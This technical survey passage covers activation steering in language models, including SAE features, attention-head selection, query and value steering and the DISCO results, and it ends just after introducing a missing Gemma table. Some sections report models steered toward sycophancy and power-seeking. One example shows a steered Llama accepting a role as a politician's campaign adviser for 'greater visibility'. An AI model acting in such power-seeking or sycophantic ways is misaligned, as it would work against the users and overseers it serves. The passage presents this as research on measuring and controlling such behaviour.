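On AxBench, ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero in any category makes the whole score zero. A method therefore can't score well by mentioning baseball in every sentence and ignoring the request. But the score doesn't measure changes in other concepts, so a steered poem about baseball could also become ruder or more sycophantic and still receive full marks. AxBench tests whether a method can steer without ruining the answer, which is a weaker requirement than changing only the intended concept.

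In the original comparison, SAE features did worse than even mean-difference vectors. Arad and colleagues then repeated the SAE part on the same model, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning of small added weight matrices) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (a steering direction trained on labelled examples) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
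| Mean-difference vector | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature, original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE feature, repeated, only features with a strong effect on the output | 0.546 | 0.470 |

They argue that the original features were a poor choice because their labels described the texts that activate them, not their effect on the output. To measure that effect, they multiply a feature's decoder direction by the model's output matrix, after normalisation, and take the 20 tokens with the highest scores. They then amplify the feature while the model reads "In my experience," and look at the token from this list that now ranks highest. With $p$ for its probability, $r$ for its rank and $|V|$ for the size of the vocabulary, the output score is approximately

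$$S_{\text{out}} \approx \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

The score is high only if the feature makes one of its own top tokens likely. An input score measures the other role. It is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are also on its list of 20.

Few features have both a high input score and a high output score. One feature in Gemma 2 2B was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was only 0.000005. Moderate steering had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing the phrase "primary school". Steering a feature for "hair", which had an output score of 0.81, produced a readable sentence about a girl's messy hair. High output scores occurred mostly in the last third of the layers, while high input scores were typical of the first half.

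Selecting features accounts for only part of the improvement in the table. Rerunning the experiment without selection produced 75% of the improvement over the original result at layer 31 and 29% at layer 20. Arad and colleagues used different instructions and a different judge model but did not retest the other methods, so mean-difference vectors might also have scored higher under the new conditions. AxBench pairs each concept with a feature, so dropping weak features also seems to drop their concepts, while the other methods' averages cover all the concepts.

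Jørgensen and Hansen improved the feature labels. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they looked for a tag that matched the posts on which the feature was often active. They kept at most 50 feature-tag pairs per forum and chose the steering strength separately for each pair. According to them, the original AxBench comparison used one strength for all features.

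On several forums, these features scored about as high as LoRA had in the original comparison, but below prompting. Their concept ratings were almost as high as those for prompting, so most of the remaining gap is in fluency and following the instruction. However, the tags are simpler than AxBench's own concepts, and prompting also scored higher on them. A fair comparison with LoRA would need LoRA results for the same tags.

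Choosing features by their output score made only a modest difference in this experiment, so features whose activity matches a human label well may steer well without a separate test of their effect on the output. Very sparse SAEs worked no better than less sparse ones.

On current evidence, prompting still leads on AxBench, and well-chosen SAE features come close to LoRA's original score. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and see more use for it in research than in products. Prompting also has side effects, as the instruction to be concise did in Cho and colleagues' experiment, and AxBench doesn't measure those either.

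### Vectors built from several features

If one concept is spread over several features, it makes sense to steer with all of them. Whatever the method for choosing the features $K$ and their amounts $c_k$, adding them gives

$$v = \sum_{k\in K} c_k w_k$$

which is again one dense vector in the residual stream. The advantage over an ordinary mean-difference vector is that an engineer can inspect its parts. In the earlier example, the expertise vector also contained half a unit of length. If the SAE has a separate feature for length, the engineer can leave it out.

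Sparse activation steering encodes examples with and without a behaviour as sparse features, compares the average feature values, and discards features that the two sets have in common. SAE-SSV uses labelled examples to select a small group of features and to learn how much to change each one. Both methods still depend on contrasting examples, so a confound stays in the steering vector if it has no recognisable feature of its own.

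SAE-targeted steering (SAE-TS) tries more directly to reduce side effects. It steers with many vectors, records how the features of the generated text change, and fits a linear map from the vectors to those changes. It then looks for a vector whose predicted effect is large on the target feature and small on other features. Feature guided activation additions (FGAA) first selects features from contrasting examples, then uses such a map to find the vector.

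Measuring effects on the generated text is better than relying on decoder directions, because it includes what later layers do with the vector. But it covers only concepts that have an SAE feature. A linear map also misses effects that appear only above a threshold, as with the medical neuron in the second section.

### RAVEL

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) directly tests whether an edit can change one fact about an entity without changing its other facts. Its dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. A city, for example, has a country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

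To edit the continent of Paris, a method first selects the features that should represent continents. The model reads a sentence about Tokyo, and the researchers copy the values of those features into the last token of "Paris" in another sentence. If the model then continues "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia", the edit has worked. If it still continues "People in Paris speak" with "French", the edit has left the language alone. The cause score is the share of successful edits, the isolation score is the share of other attributes that stay the same, and

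$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Isolation})$$

An edit that changes nothing would score about 50%. Its cause score would be 0, and its isolation score would be about 1 because the test uses only facts the model gets right. On Llama 2 7B, SAE features scored only 48.6% for new entities and 46.8% for new sentences. The best method, multi-task distributed alignment search (MDAS), scored 60.1% and 65.6%. MDAS finds a subspace of the residual stream by training on labelled edits, with a penalty for changing other attributes.

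Huang and colleagues point out that SAE edits also introduce reconstruction error. The edit replaces the model's activation with an imperfect copy, so it can change an answer even if the chosen features are right. The other methods they compare use exactly reversible transformations.

Newer SAEs score higher. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reports an overall score of 0.706 and a cause score of 0.676 for a widely used SAE on Gemma-2-2B, which implies an isolation score of about 0.74. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports similar scores for another SAE on that model, 0.717 overall and 0.736 for isolation. So with both SAEs, about a quarter of the attributes that should have stayed the same still changed.

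The scores of about 0.49 and 0.71 come from different models and procedures, so the rise doesn't measure progress in SAEs. The newer tests come from SAEBench, a collection of SAE benchmarks. SAEBench trains a mask to select which features to copy, and the mask supplies some of the supervision that the SAE lacks. A fair comparison with MDAS would need the same model and labelled edits.

A high RAVEL score also doesn't prove that an SAE has found the model's own concepts. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. These scored 0.73 on RAVEL, against 0.72 for ordinary SAEs. But the constraint still leaves substantial room for learning. Since $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$, each decoder direction can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a learned direction perpendicular to its starting point, while two random directions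 in this model typically have a cosine of 0.02.

The SAEs with completely frozen decoder directions are therefore the better comparison. They scored 0.57 to 0.62, so learning the directions adds roughly 0.1 to 0.17. Most of the score remains without learned directions because a trained mask can pick useful combinations from tens of thousands of random ones.

*C²R* (2026) added a training penalty that reduced both splitting and absorption, but its RAVEL scores stayed about the same as those of ordinary SAEs. Either these faults matter little for this kind of edit, or the trained mask makes up for them by selecting all the pieces of a split concept. They may matter more when steering with a single feature, because no mask selects the other pieces.

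RAVEL scores are fairly stable. When Chanin ran the test five times on one SAE, the overall score varied by only about 0.001. Two other SAEBench tests of isolation remove the features most closely tied to one concept and measure how much this affects classifiers for that concept and for others. These tests were much less reliable, and their scores could fall as training improved the SAE, so a better score on them is weak evidence that an SAE separates concepts better.

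Some of the remaining entanglement seems to come from the model itself. Huang and colleagues found that all five supervised methods had difficulty separating a city's country from its language, and its latitude from its longitude, though language and continent could be separated. The layer also mattered. When MDAS edited a city's country, the isolation score rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, so the same attribute can be much easier to change alone at one layer than at another.

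## Steering selected attention heads and dimensions

Each attention block adds up the outputs of many heads, and different heads carry different information. A steering vector for the whole residual stream does not distinguish between heads. If only some heads carry the target concept, steering those heads alone might leave more of the model's other behaviour unchanged.

### Inference-time intervention

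The best-known early method of this kind is inference-time intervention (ITI). In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) applied it to LLaMA 7B and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. For each of the model's 1,024 heads, they recorded the output at the end of a question and its answer, then trained a probe, a linear classifier that uses this output to separate true answers from false ones. Many probes did no better than chance, while the best was 83.3% accurate.

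They kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and steered only those:

$$o_i^{(h)} \leftarrow o_i^{(h)} + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h$$

Here $\theta_h$ is a unit vector that points from the average output on false answers to the average on true ones, and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the head's output along that direction. A strength of 20 therefore moves each head's output by 20 standard deviations.

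A model can avoid falsehoods by always replying "I have no comment", so the main score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones. ITI raised this score from 30.5% to 42.3% on LLaMA 7B, and from 32.5% to 65.1% on Alpaca, a version trained to follow instructions. But putting worked examples in the prompt did better than ITI on LLaMA 7B (49.5% against 43.5%) when each method could use only 5% of the questions.

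Li and colleagues also compared ways of choosing what to steer, using the best steering strength for each. The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much steering changes next-token predictions on ordinary web text.

| What they steered | Strength | True and informative | True | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 30.5% | 31.6% | 0 |
| All heads | 5 | 35.4% | 37.1% | 0.08 |
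| Single dimensions with the largest probe weights | 15 | 39.2% | 55.3% | 1.95 |
| 48 selected heads | 20 | 42.3% | 45.1% | 0.27 |

Steering smaller units can disturb ordinary text more. Steering only selected heads gave the best score, but it disturbed ordinary text more than steering all heads did, because its best strength was four times as high. Steering single dimensions, equal in number to those in the 48 heads, disturbed ordinary text about seven times as much as steering those heads.

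ITI also raised accuracy on three other tests of knowledge by 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points. These tests reward true answers too, so they provide little evidence of side effects on unrelated behaviours.

Although ITI changes head outputs, it amounts to a form of residual steering. Each head's output matrix $W_O^{(h)}$ carries the change into the stream, so in every layer the selected heads $S$ together add one constant vector:

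$$\alpha \sum_{h\in S} \sigma_h\,\theta_h W_O^{(h)}$$

Li and colleagues note that an engineer can store this vector permanently in the model's weights. The mean-difference vector for a whole attention block is a similar sum over all its heads, so selecting heads drops terms from the sum. This removes a confound that comes from the dropped heads. In the earlier example, the expertise vector would lose its length component if the dropped heads supplied it. But the remaining vector can still cause side effects, like any other vector in the stream.

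### Heads that predict a concept and heads that cause it

An accurate probe on a head's output doesn't show that the model uses what the probe detects. *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which the user asks for a critique of a haiku and adds either "I love this haiku" or "I hate this haiku". The model tends to flatter in the first case and criticise in the second. If a head only copied the word "love" or "hate", a probe on its output could separate the two prompts perfectly, even if no later layer used that copy to determine how harsh the critique is.

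Their method, generative causal mediation (GCM), looks for heads that change the answer. The model first answers both prompts, which gives a flattering and a critical response of about 128 tokens each. It then processes the "love" prompt $p$ again, but with one head's output replaced by that head's output on the "hate" prompt $p'$. This replacement is called activation patching. The head's indirect effect is

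$$\mathrm{IE}_h = m\big(p \;\big|\; o^{(h)} \leftarrow o^{(h)}(p')\big) - m(p)$$

where $m$ measures how strongly the model favours the critical response over the flattering one. A head whose copy of "hate" goes unused gets a score of about zero. Testing every head this way takes a lot of computation, so a second version, attribution patching, estimates the effects from gradients. A third version removes heads instead of replacing their outputs.

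The researchers compared these versions with ITI's probes and with random selection. They used three models with 10.7 to 14 billion parameters and three tasks: making the model less sycophantic about haikus, making it refuse more often, and making it answer in verse. For each selection method, they tried ten steering strengths and twelve proportions of heads, from 1% to 100%. An answer succeeded only if a judge model gave it full marks for the concept, relevance and fluency. The first column below shows the average across three ways of steering the chosen heads, and the second shows results for mean-difference vectors alone.

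| How the heads were chosen | Average success, all steering methods | Average success, mean-difference vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 40% | 51% |
| Attribution patching | 40% | 51% |
| Probes, as in ITI | 34% | 37% |
| At random | 27% | 32% |
| Removing heads | 26% | 41% |

These averages are low because they include many settings that were too weak or too strong. With good settings, steering at most 5% of the heads succeeded at least 80% of the time, except for refusal on one model. With mean-difference vectors, choosing heads with probes was only about five points better than choosing them at random, while choosing them with patching was nearly twenty points better. Patching's advantage was much less consistent when the researchers trained the steering on example responses, presumably because training can compensate for a poor choice of heads.

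Removing heads is also a causal test, but it can miss heads that substitute for each other. If either of two heads is enough to produce a behaviour, removing one changes nothing, so both score zero. Patching misses heads in the opposite case, where a change needs both heads and patching either one alone has no effect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) examines such hidden interactions. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues) instead looks for a minimal set of heads that is necessary and sufficient for toxic text.

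Steering did not always require selecting heads. On Qwen 14B, adding the mean-difference vectors to all heads at strength 1 succeeded in 94% to 100% of cases on the three tasks. But at strength 2, success at inducing refusals fell from 94% to 6%. When only the top 9% of heads selected by attribution patching were steered, success at inducing refusals stayed between 82% and 94% at every strength from 3 to 8. Selecting heads therefore made success less sensitive to strength, at least for this task. The researchers did not try strengths below 1, where steering all heads may also have been stable.

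The chosen heads and vectors transferred only partly to new datasets, where success was 10–30% for sycophancy, 40–80% for refusal and 20–80% for verse. As on AxBench, the success measure doesn't cover changes in other behaviours.

Patching can sometimes separate two behaviours that a probe would mix up. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares heads under two kinds of patch, one involving a misleading user opinion and the other involving swapped answer labels. Some early heads mattered only for the first and probably carry the user's opinion. Later heads mattered for both and seem to retrieve the answer. Intervening on a few of the early heads substantially reduced sycophantic agreement. In principle, the later heads could still retrieve the right answer after this intervention, but that would not guarantee that the model still accepts a justified correction.

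### Single dimensions

The output of a head is itself a vector of about 128 numbers, and not all of them may be useful for steering. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, start from the fact that multiplying an activation $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ adds up one vector for each dimension:

$$xW = \sum_i x_i w_i$$

where $w_i$ is row $i$ of the matrix. Changing the single number $x_i$ therefore changes only how much of $w_i$ enters the result.

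The researchers tested this on one head of Llama 2 7B with yes-or-no questions. The unsteered model answered 70.5% correctly. Steering the whole head raised accuracy to 71.6% with ITI and 73.7% with SADI, which adapts the change to the current activation. They then steered 32 of the head's dimensions one at a time. Some raised accuracy and others lowered it, and the best reached 74.5%. Because this was the best of 32 results, it is probably partly due to chance, and its small lead over SADI is weak evidence that steering a single dimension works better. Steering four helpful dimensions together raised accuracy further, and adding two harmful ones reduced it.

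Their method, AUSteer, chooses dimensions by comparing pairs of correct and incorrect responses. If a dimension is higher for the correct response in 90 of 100 pairs, its score $s_i$ is 0.9. If it is lower in 90 of them, the score is also 0.9, but the method steers it the other way:

$$x_i \leftarrow (1 \pm \alpha s_i)\,x_i$$

Because this rule multiplies the activation, it can move negative values in the wrong direction. Suppose a dimension is −2 for correct responses and −3 for incorrect ones. The dimension is higher for correct responses, so the rule uses the plus sign. With $\alpha s_i = 0.5$, the rule changes −3 to −4.5, which is further from −2.

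AUSteer nonetheless did well on five tests of common sense and arithmetic. The table gives average accuracy in per cent:

| Method | Numbers steered | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0 | 56.0 | 78.2 | 78.6 |
| CAA (residual stream) | 3,584 or 4,096 | 58.5 | 81.1 | 80.6 |
| ITI | 2 to 64 heads | 59.0 | 81.2 | 80.2 |
| SADI | 2 to 64 heads | 59.5 | 82.1 | 80.8 |
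| AUSteer in attention heads | at most 100 | 59.6 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| AUSteer in MLPs | at most 100 | 61.3 | 84.0 | 81.5 |

The choice of dimensions matters, because steering random dimensions on Gemma gave only 79.1%, less than a point above no steering. The adaptive rule also contributes, since replacing it with a fixed vector lowered the result from 84.0% to 82.1%, equal to SADI's. However, the score $s_i$ measures correlation, as does the accuracy of ITI's probes. *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation* (Doan, Le and Nguyen, 2026) treats the choice of dimensions as a causal problem and learns a sparse mask over them.

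Steering fewer numbers doesn't necessarily change fewer concepts. A single $w_i$ can be a dense vector, like the decoder direction of an SAE feature, and a large change in one dimension can disturb more than small changes in thousands. The five tests measure the abilities that Feng and colleagues wanted to improve, so they don't show whether AUSteer has fewer side effects.

### Evidence for the residual stream

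Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, found that steering is generally more effective in the residual stream than in the outputs of individual blocks. They compared four places in each layer of Llama 7B Chat: the output of the attention block, the stream after that output joins it, the output of the MLP, and the stream after the whole layer. At each place, they computed a mean-difference vector and measured the probability the steered model assigned to the target answer. Steering tended to work best in the stream at around layer 13 of 32.

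Part of the reason may be how the vectors arise, since the same vector would have the same effect at the last two sites. The stream adds up everything that earlier blocks have written, so its mean-difference vector is also a sum:

$$v_{\text{stream}} = v_{\text{embedding}} + \sum_{b} v_b$$

where $v_b$ is the mean difference in the output of block $b$, and the sum runs over all attention blocks and MLPs so far. A vector from one block contains only that block's contribution. The stream vector combines all of them, which should make it stronger, but it also collects every confound along the way.

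The comparison doesn't directly contradict the results for selected heads. Im and Li steered whole attention blocks, not a few heads spread over many layers. In their comparison of methods, "ITI" refers to adding a classifier's weight vector to the residual stream. They also measured effectiveness, and a site can be more effective without being more specific.

They also found that adding the mean-difference vector to the residual stream made the target answer less likely on questions where the unsteered model already preferred it. This happened for all seven behaviours, with drops of 7 to 53 percentage points. The vector still helped overall because it made the target answer more likely on the other questions.

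The best site to steer may depend on the behaviour, since *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports the opposite ranking of sites for sycophancy. Steering the residual stream or MLPs often degraded the text, while steering attention heads gave more stable control. The paper suggests that attention heads work better because they carry information from the user's objection to the model's next answer, which sycophancy depends on. In Gemma 3, the heads whose outputs best predicted sycophancy attended mostly to the later part of the dialogue, where the objection appears.

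### The pathway of a residual vector

A vector in the residual stream can affect an attention head by changing its attention weights or the values it copies. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha measured how much of the effect of refusal steering depends on each. Before generating each new token, they ran the model without steering and stored its attention weights, then ran it with steering but made it use the stored weights. In a separate test, they did the same with the values.

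On average across three models and two sets of prompts, holding all attention weights fixed reduced the steering effect by 8.83%, and holding the values fixed reduced it by 64%. The reductions ranged from 3% to 15% for the weights and from 47% to 96% for the values. Removing the vector's direct effect on the MLPs reduced the steering effect by 45%. The reductions add up to more than 100% because the pathways interact. For example, changing the values also changes the inputs to later MLPs.

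The unsteered run takes as input the text that the steered model has written, so the stored weights still reflect any effect of steering on earlier words. The 8.83% covers only the further changes the vector causes in attention as the model predicts the next token.

Arithmetic partly explains the difference between weights and values. Ignoring normalisation, adding the same vector at every token shifts all the values in a head equally, so the head's output shifts no matter which tokens it attends to. The attention weights change only if the shift in the query changes the scores of some keys more than others.

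*Small Vectors, Big Effects* reports a similar result for a vector that improves mathematical reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B when added just before the last layer. The vector's effect through attention came from the values and was largely independent of the attention weights. This is weaker evidence than a result from the middle layers would be, because attention has little chance to reroute information with only one layer left.

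Cheng and colleagues also found that some heads came to express the opposite of the intended concept. Each head multiplies the steering vector by its own value and output matrices, and the result may not point towards the concept. These heads partly cancel the contributions of others, so the engineer may need to steer more strongly, which also increases side effects. Steering only selected heads lets the engineer leave out those that work against the intended concept.

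The small loss from fixing the attention weights in the pathway experiment doesn't show that query steering would be weak. The experiment covers one behaviour and one steering layer per model, and it uses vectors made for the residual stream. Such a vector reaches the queries only through each head's query matrix, and it can't be so strong that it disrupts the rest of the network. A vector made for the queries of a few heads can be much stronger there. Torop and colleagues also found that more heads separate concepts well in their queries than in their outputs.

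## Steering queries, keys and values inside an attention head

The queries and keys of an attention head determine how much weight each token gets, and the values determine what the head copies from it. A steering vector therefore has different effects when added to the queries, the keys or the values.

### What each vector changes

Let $q$, $k$ and $v$ be steering vectors for the queries, keys and values of one head, with strengths $\alpha_q$, $\alpha_k$ and $\alpha_v$. Adding $\alpha_q q$ to token $i$'s query changes its score for token $j$ to

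$$\tilde s_{ij} = \frac{(Q_i + \alpha_q q)\cdot K_j}{\sqrt{d'}} = s_{ij} + \frac{\alpha_q\, q\cdot K_j}{\sqrt{d'}}$$

The score changes by an amount that depends on how well token $j$'s key matches the steering vector. The new term doesn't contain $Q_i$, so steering favours the same tokens whichever token the head is working on. Only differences between the changes matter, as the ratio of two attention weights shows:

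$$\frac{\tilde A_{ij}}{\tilde A_{im}} = \frac{A_{ij}}{A_{im}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha_q\, q\cdot (K_j - K_m)}{\sqrt{d'}}\right)$$

Suppose a head has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens, which give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A steering vector that matches only the third key raises the third score by 2. The scores are now 2, 1 and 2, and the weights are 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. The first two tokens lose weight although their scores are unchanged, and the ratio between their weights stays at 2.7 to 1. If the vector had raised all three scores by 2, the weights would not have changed.

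Adding a vector to every key has exactly that result:

$$\frac{Q_i\cdot (K_j + \alpha_k k)}{\sqrt{d'}} = s_{ij} + \frac{\alpha_k\, Q_i\cdot k}{\sqrt{d'}}$$

The extra term is the same for every token $j$, so the softmax cancels it. Steering the queries as well adds a further term, $\alpha_q\alpha_k\, q\cdot k/\sqrt{d'}$, which cancels for the same reason.

Some models add a trained constant, called a bias, to every key, which is the same operation as key steering. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür, 2023) replaced the key biases with random numbers between −5 and 5 in models based on RoBERTa-large, an older language model. Accuracy on three text classification tasks stayed the same to four decimal places. On one of those tasks, randomizing the query biases in the same way lowered accuracy from 96% to 70%, and randomizing the value biases lowered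 it to 49%.

The cancellation requires adding the same vector to the key of every token that the query can attend to. If an engineer steers only the tokens after the prompt, as in CAA, adding a vector to their keys raises or lowers their scores relative to those of the prompt tokens, which changes the attention weights.

For the values, the weights sum to one, so the steering vector passes through the average unchanged. With all three kinds of steering together, the head's output is

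$$\tilde o_i = \sum_{j\le i}\tilde A_{ij}\,(V_j + \alpha_v v) = \sum_{j\le i}\tilde A_{ij} V_j + \alpha_v v$$

Value steering therefore adds a constant to the residual stream, as ITI does, and can cause side effects in the same ways. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) points out that trained value biases are similarly redundant, because a constant added after the attention block can replace them. No constant can replace query steering, because the change it makes to the stream depends on the text.

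Value steering is also less selective in models where several heads share keys and values. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads with their own queries but only 256 sets of values, so a vector added to one set of values enters the outputs of four heads.

### Rotary position encoding

The key result needs a correction for most current models, which rotate queries and keys according to the token's position. Rotary position encoding splits each vector into pairs of numbers and turns every pair by an angle proportional to the position, with a different speed for each pair. Let $R_i$ be the rotation for position $i$. As *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (2025) explains, the score then depends on the distance between the two tokens:

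$$(R_i Q_i)\cdot(R_j K_j) = Q_i\cdot (R_{j-i} K_j)$$

A key vector added before the rotation turns along with the key, and the extra term becomes

$$\frac{\alpha_k\, Q_i\cdot (R_{j-i}\, k)}{\sqrt{d'}}$$

If the engineer adds the vector to the keys before the rotation, the extra term differs from token to token, so it no longer cancels. For example, if a single pair of coordinates turns by 30 degrees per token, and the query and the key steering vector are both $(1, 0)$, their product is 1 for the current token, 0.87 for the one before it, 0 for the token three places back and −1 for the token six places back. Key steering therefore changes how much the head attends to tokens at different distances. If the engineer adds the vector after the rotation, the extra term is the same for every token and has no effect.

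A steering vector $q$ added to the query before the rotary position embedding contributes $\alpha_q\, q\cdot(R_{j-i}K_j)/\sqrt{d'}$ to token $j$'s attention score, so the change depends on the token's distance from the query position as well as its key.

In *The Amazing Effect of the Bias Term*, 苏剑林 (2023) trained two language models with rotary encoding on 512-token texts, one with query and key biases and one without. At that length, both predicted about 52% of next tokens correctly. At 4,096 tokens, the model with biases predicted 40% correctly and the model without them 18%. In one examined layer, the product of the two biases was the largest term in the attention scores, and it fell as the distance between tokens grew. The experiment changed both biases together, and later repetitions gave unstable results, so it is weak evidence for how much a key vector matters.

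### What reweighting can and cannot do

A head with steered queries still outputs a weighted average of values that are already in the context. Suppose the three values in the earlier example contain 0, 1 and 3 units of a concept. The output contains 0.5 units before steering and 1.4 after. At higher strengths, the weight of the third token approaches one and the output approaches 3 units, but it can't exceed 3. Value steering doesn't have this limit, so adding 5 units to every value raises the output from 0.5 to 5.5.

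Query steering therefore needs a token in the context whose value contains the concept. If none of the three values contained it, no choice of attention weights would produce it in this head. The first token of a text can attend only to itself, so query steering doesn't affect its attention.

The head also weights each token's value as a whole. If the third value contains 2 units of formality and the others contain none, steering the query raises formality in the output from 0.2 to 0.8 units along with the target concept. Query steering can favour one token over another, but it can't select one concept within a token's value. It can therefore entangle concepts whatever the angle between their directions.

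The limit applies to one head's output, given its values. The outputs of many steered heads can add up to a large change in the residual stream, which later MLPs can turn into other concepts. The values can also change when an engineer steers queries in several layers, because later layers compute their values from a stream that steering in earlier layers has already altered. As the model generates text, the steered words join the context, and later tokens can attend to them.

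The limit also doesn't protect the information that the head used before steering. In the example, steering lowers the first token's weight from 0.67 to 0.42, and at higher strengths the weight approaches zero, even if the correct answer depends on that token.

### Where concepts are linearly separable

The main study of these sites is *DISCO* (short for "disentangled communication" steering), which Torop and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025. Its three variants add mean-difference vectors to the queries (DISCO-Q), the values (DISCO-V), or both (DISCO-QV).

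Torop and colleagues first tested how well each site separates texts with a concept from texts without it. Let $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ be the average activations of the two groups at one site. Their classifier assigns a new activation $x$ to the first group if

$$\left(x - \frac{\mu^+ + \mu^-}{2}\right)\cdot(\mu^+ - \mu^-) > 0$$

which is the same as choosing the nearer average. They applied it to the queries, values and outputs of every head in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The four datasets covered truthfulness, power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility.

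In all eight combinations of model and dataset, classifiers reached high accuracy on a larger share of queries and values than of head outputs. This may be because a token's query and value come directly from its own attention input, whereas the head's output also mixes in values from other tokens. The classifiers use the last token, which can attend to the whole text, so this mixing may dilute the difference between the groups. Accuracy was generally highest in the middle layers of Llama and Gemma.

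High accuracy at separating concepts doesn't show that a site is good for steering. Keys separated the concepts better than head outputs did, but without rotary position embeddings, adding the same vector to every key doesn't change the attention weights.

### Why the attention input ties the strengths together

Torop and colleagues compared DISCO with other methods, including one that adds a vector to the attention input. They call this method communication steering because attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens.

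Let $\Delta z$ be the mean-difference vector at the attention input. Adding it with strength $\alpha$ gives

$$(z_i + \alpha\,\Delta z)W_Q = Q_i + \alpha\,\Delta z\,W_Q, \qquad (z_i + \alpha\,\Delta z)W_V = V_i + \alpha\,\Delta z\,W_V$$

Averaging the queries over a set of examples gives the same result as averaging the attention inputs and then multiplying by $W_Q$. The mean-difference vector for the queries is therefore $q = \Delta z\,W_Q$, and likewise $v = \Delta z\,W_V$ for the values. The keys shift by $\alpha\,\Delta z\,W_K$, which cancels. So steering the attention input with strength $\alpha$ is the same as steering the queries and values of every head in that layer with

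$$\alpha_q = \alpha_v = \alpha$$

DISCO allows the two strengths to differ and also allows the engineer to steer only some heads.

The proof leaves out rotary encoding. Steering the attention input shifts the keys before they are rotated, so the key term doesn't cancel in a model with rotary encoding. To match attention-input steering exactly in such a model, DISCO would have to steer the keys too, with the same strength. Torop and colleagues don't report how large this difference is in practice.

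"Disentangled" refers only to the separate strengths. It does not mean that the query and value vectors carry different concepts, or that either is free of unrelated concepts, because both come from the same $\Delta z$. If $\Delta z$ contains half a unit of length for each unit of expertise, as in the second section's example, both vectors start from that mixture. $W_Q$ and $W_V$ may weaken either part, but nothing in the method makes them do so.

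### The DISCO experiments

Torop and colleagues compared the three variants with seven other steering methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They steered the models toward and away from power-seeking, corrigibility and wealth-seeking, and GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 4. In one test question, a politician invites the model to become a campaign adviser. Unsteered Llama answered that it would probably decline, which scored 1. When its queries and values were steered, its answer accepted the offer, gave greater visibility as one reason, and scored 4.

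The evaluation used two versions of TruthfulQA. In the multiple-choice version, the model chooses between a correct and an incorrect answer. In the open version, an answer counts only if it is both true and informative. Counting both versions, the evaluation had eight tests per model and 16 in total.

For the three judged behaviours, the researchers first searched for the highest strength at which the judge called at most 3% of answers degraded. They then tried ten evenly spaced strengths up to that point and kept the best. For methods that act on heads, they also varied how many of the most accurate heads to steer. For methods that act on whole layers, they chose between the most accurate layer and all layers. They made all these choices using questions separate from the test set.

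In both tables, ↑ marks tests in which the researchers promoted the behaviour and higher scores are better, and ↓ marks tests in which they suppressed it and lower scores are better. The TruthfulQA columns are percentages, and the best result in each column is in bold. The first table shows Llama 3.1 8B:

| What they steered | Power ↑ | Corrigible ↑ | Wealth ↑ | TruthfulQA, choice | TruthfulQA, open | Power ↓ | Corrigible ↓ | Wealth ↓ |
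|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.83 | 1.94 | 1.71 | 72.0 | 46.1 | 1.83 | 1.94 | 1.71 |
| Stream after a layer (CAA) | 2.49 | 2.78 | 2.11 | 81.5 | 77.0 | 1.33 | 1.54 | 1.40 |
| Selected head outputs (ITI) | 2.62 | 2.59 | 2.14 | 78.6 | 67.1 | 1.29 | 1.72 | 1.32 |
| Stream after attention | 2.25 | 2.96 | 1.98 | 76.9 | 74.9 | 1.32 | 1.60 | 1.47 |
| MLP input | 1.80 | 1.94 | 1.69 | 72.0 | 58.8 | 1.97 | 2.03 | 1.71 |
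| MLP output | 2.15 | 2.52 | 1.71 | 71.2 | 71.8 | 1.79 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| Attention input | 2.91 | 2.99 | 2.25 | 82.7 | 82.3 | 1.32 | 1.37 | 1.38 |
| Attention block output | 2.62 | 2.60 | 1.93 | 78.6 | 67.1 | 1.36 | 1.79 | 1.33 |
| Queries (DISCO-Q) | 2.54 | 3.29 | 2.05 | **84.4** | 65.8 | **1.22** | 1.66 | 1.58 |
| Values (DISCO-V) | 2.98 | 2.93 | 2.43 | 79.0 | **83.1** | 1.31 | **1.28** | 1.24 |
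| Queries and values (DISCO-QV) | **3.11** | **3.49** | **2.47** | **84.4** | 80.7 | 1.25 | 1.33 | **1.17** |

The second shows Gemma 2 9B:

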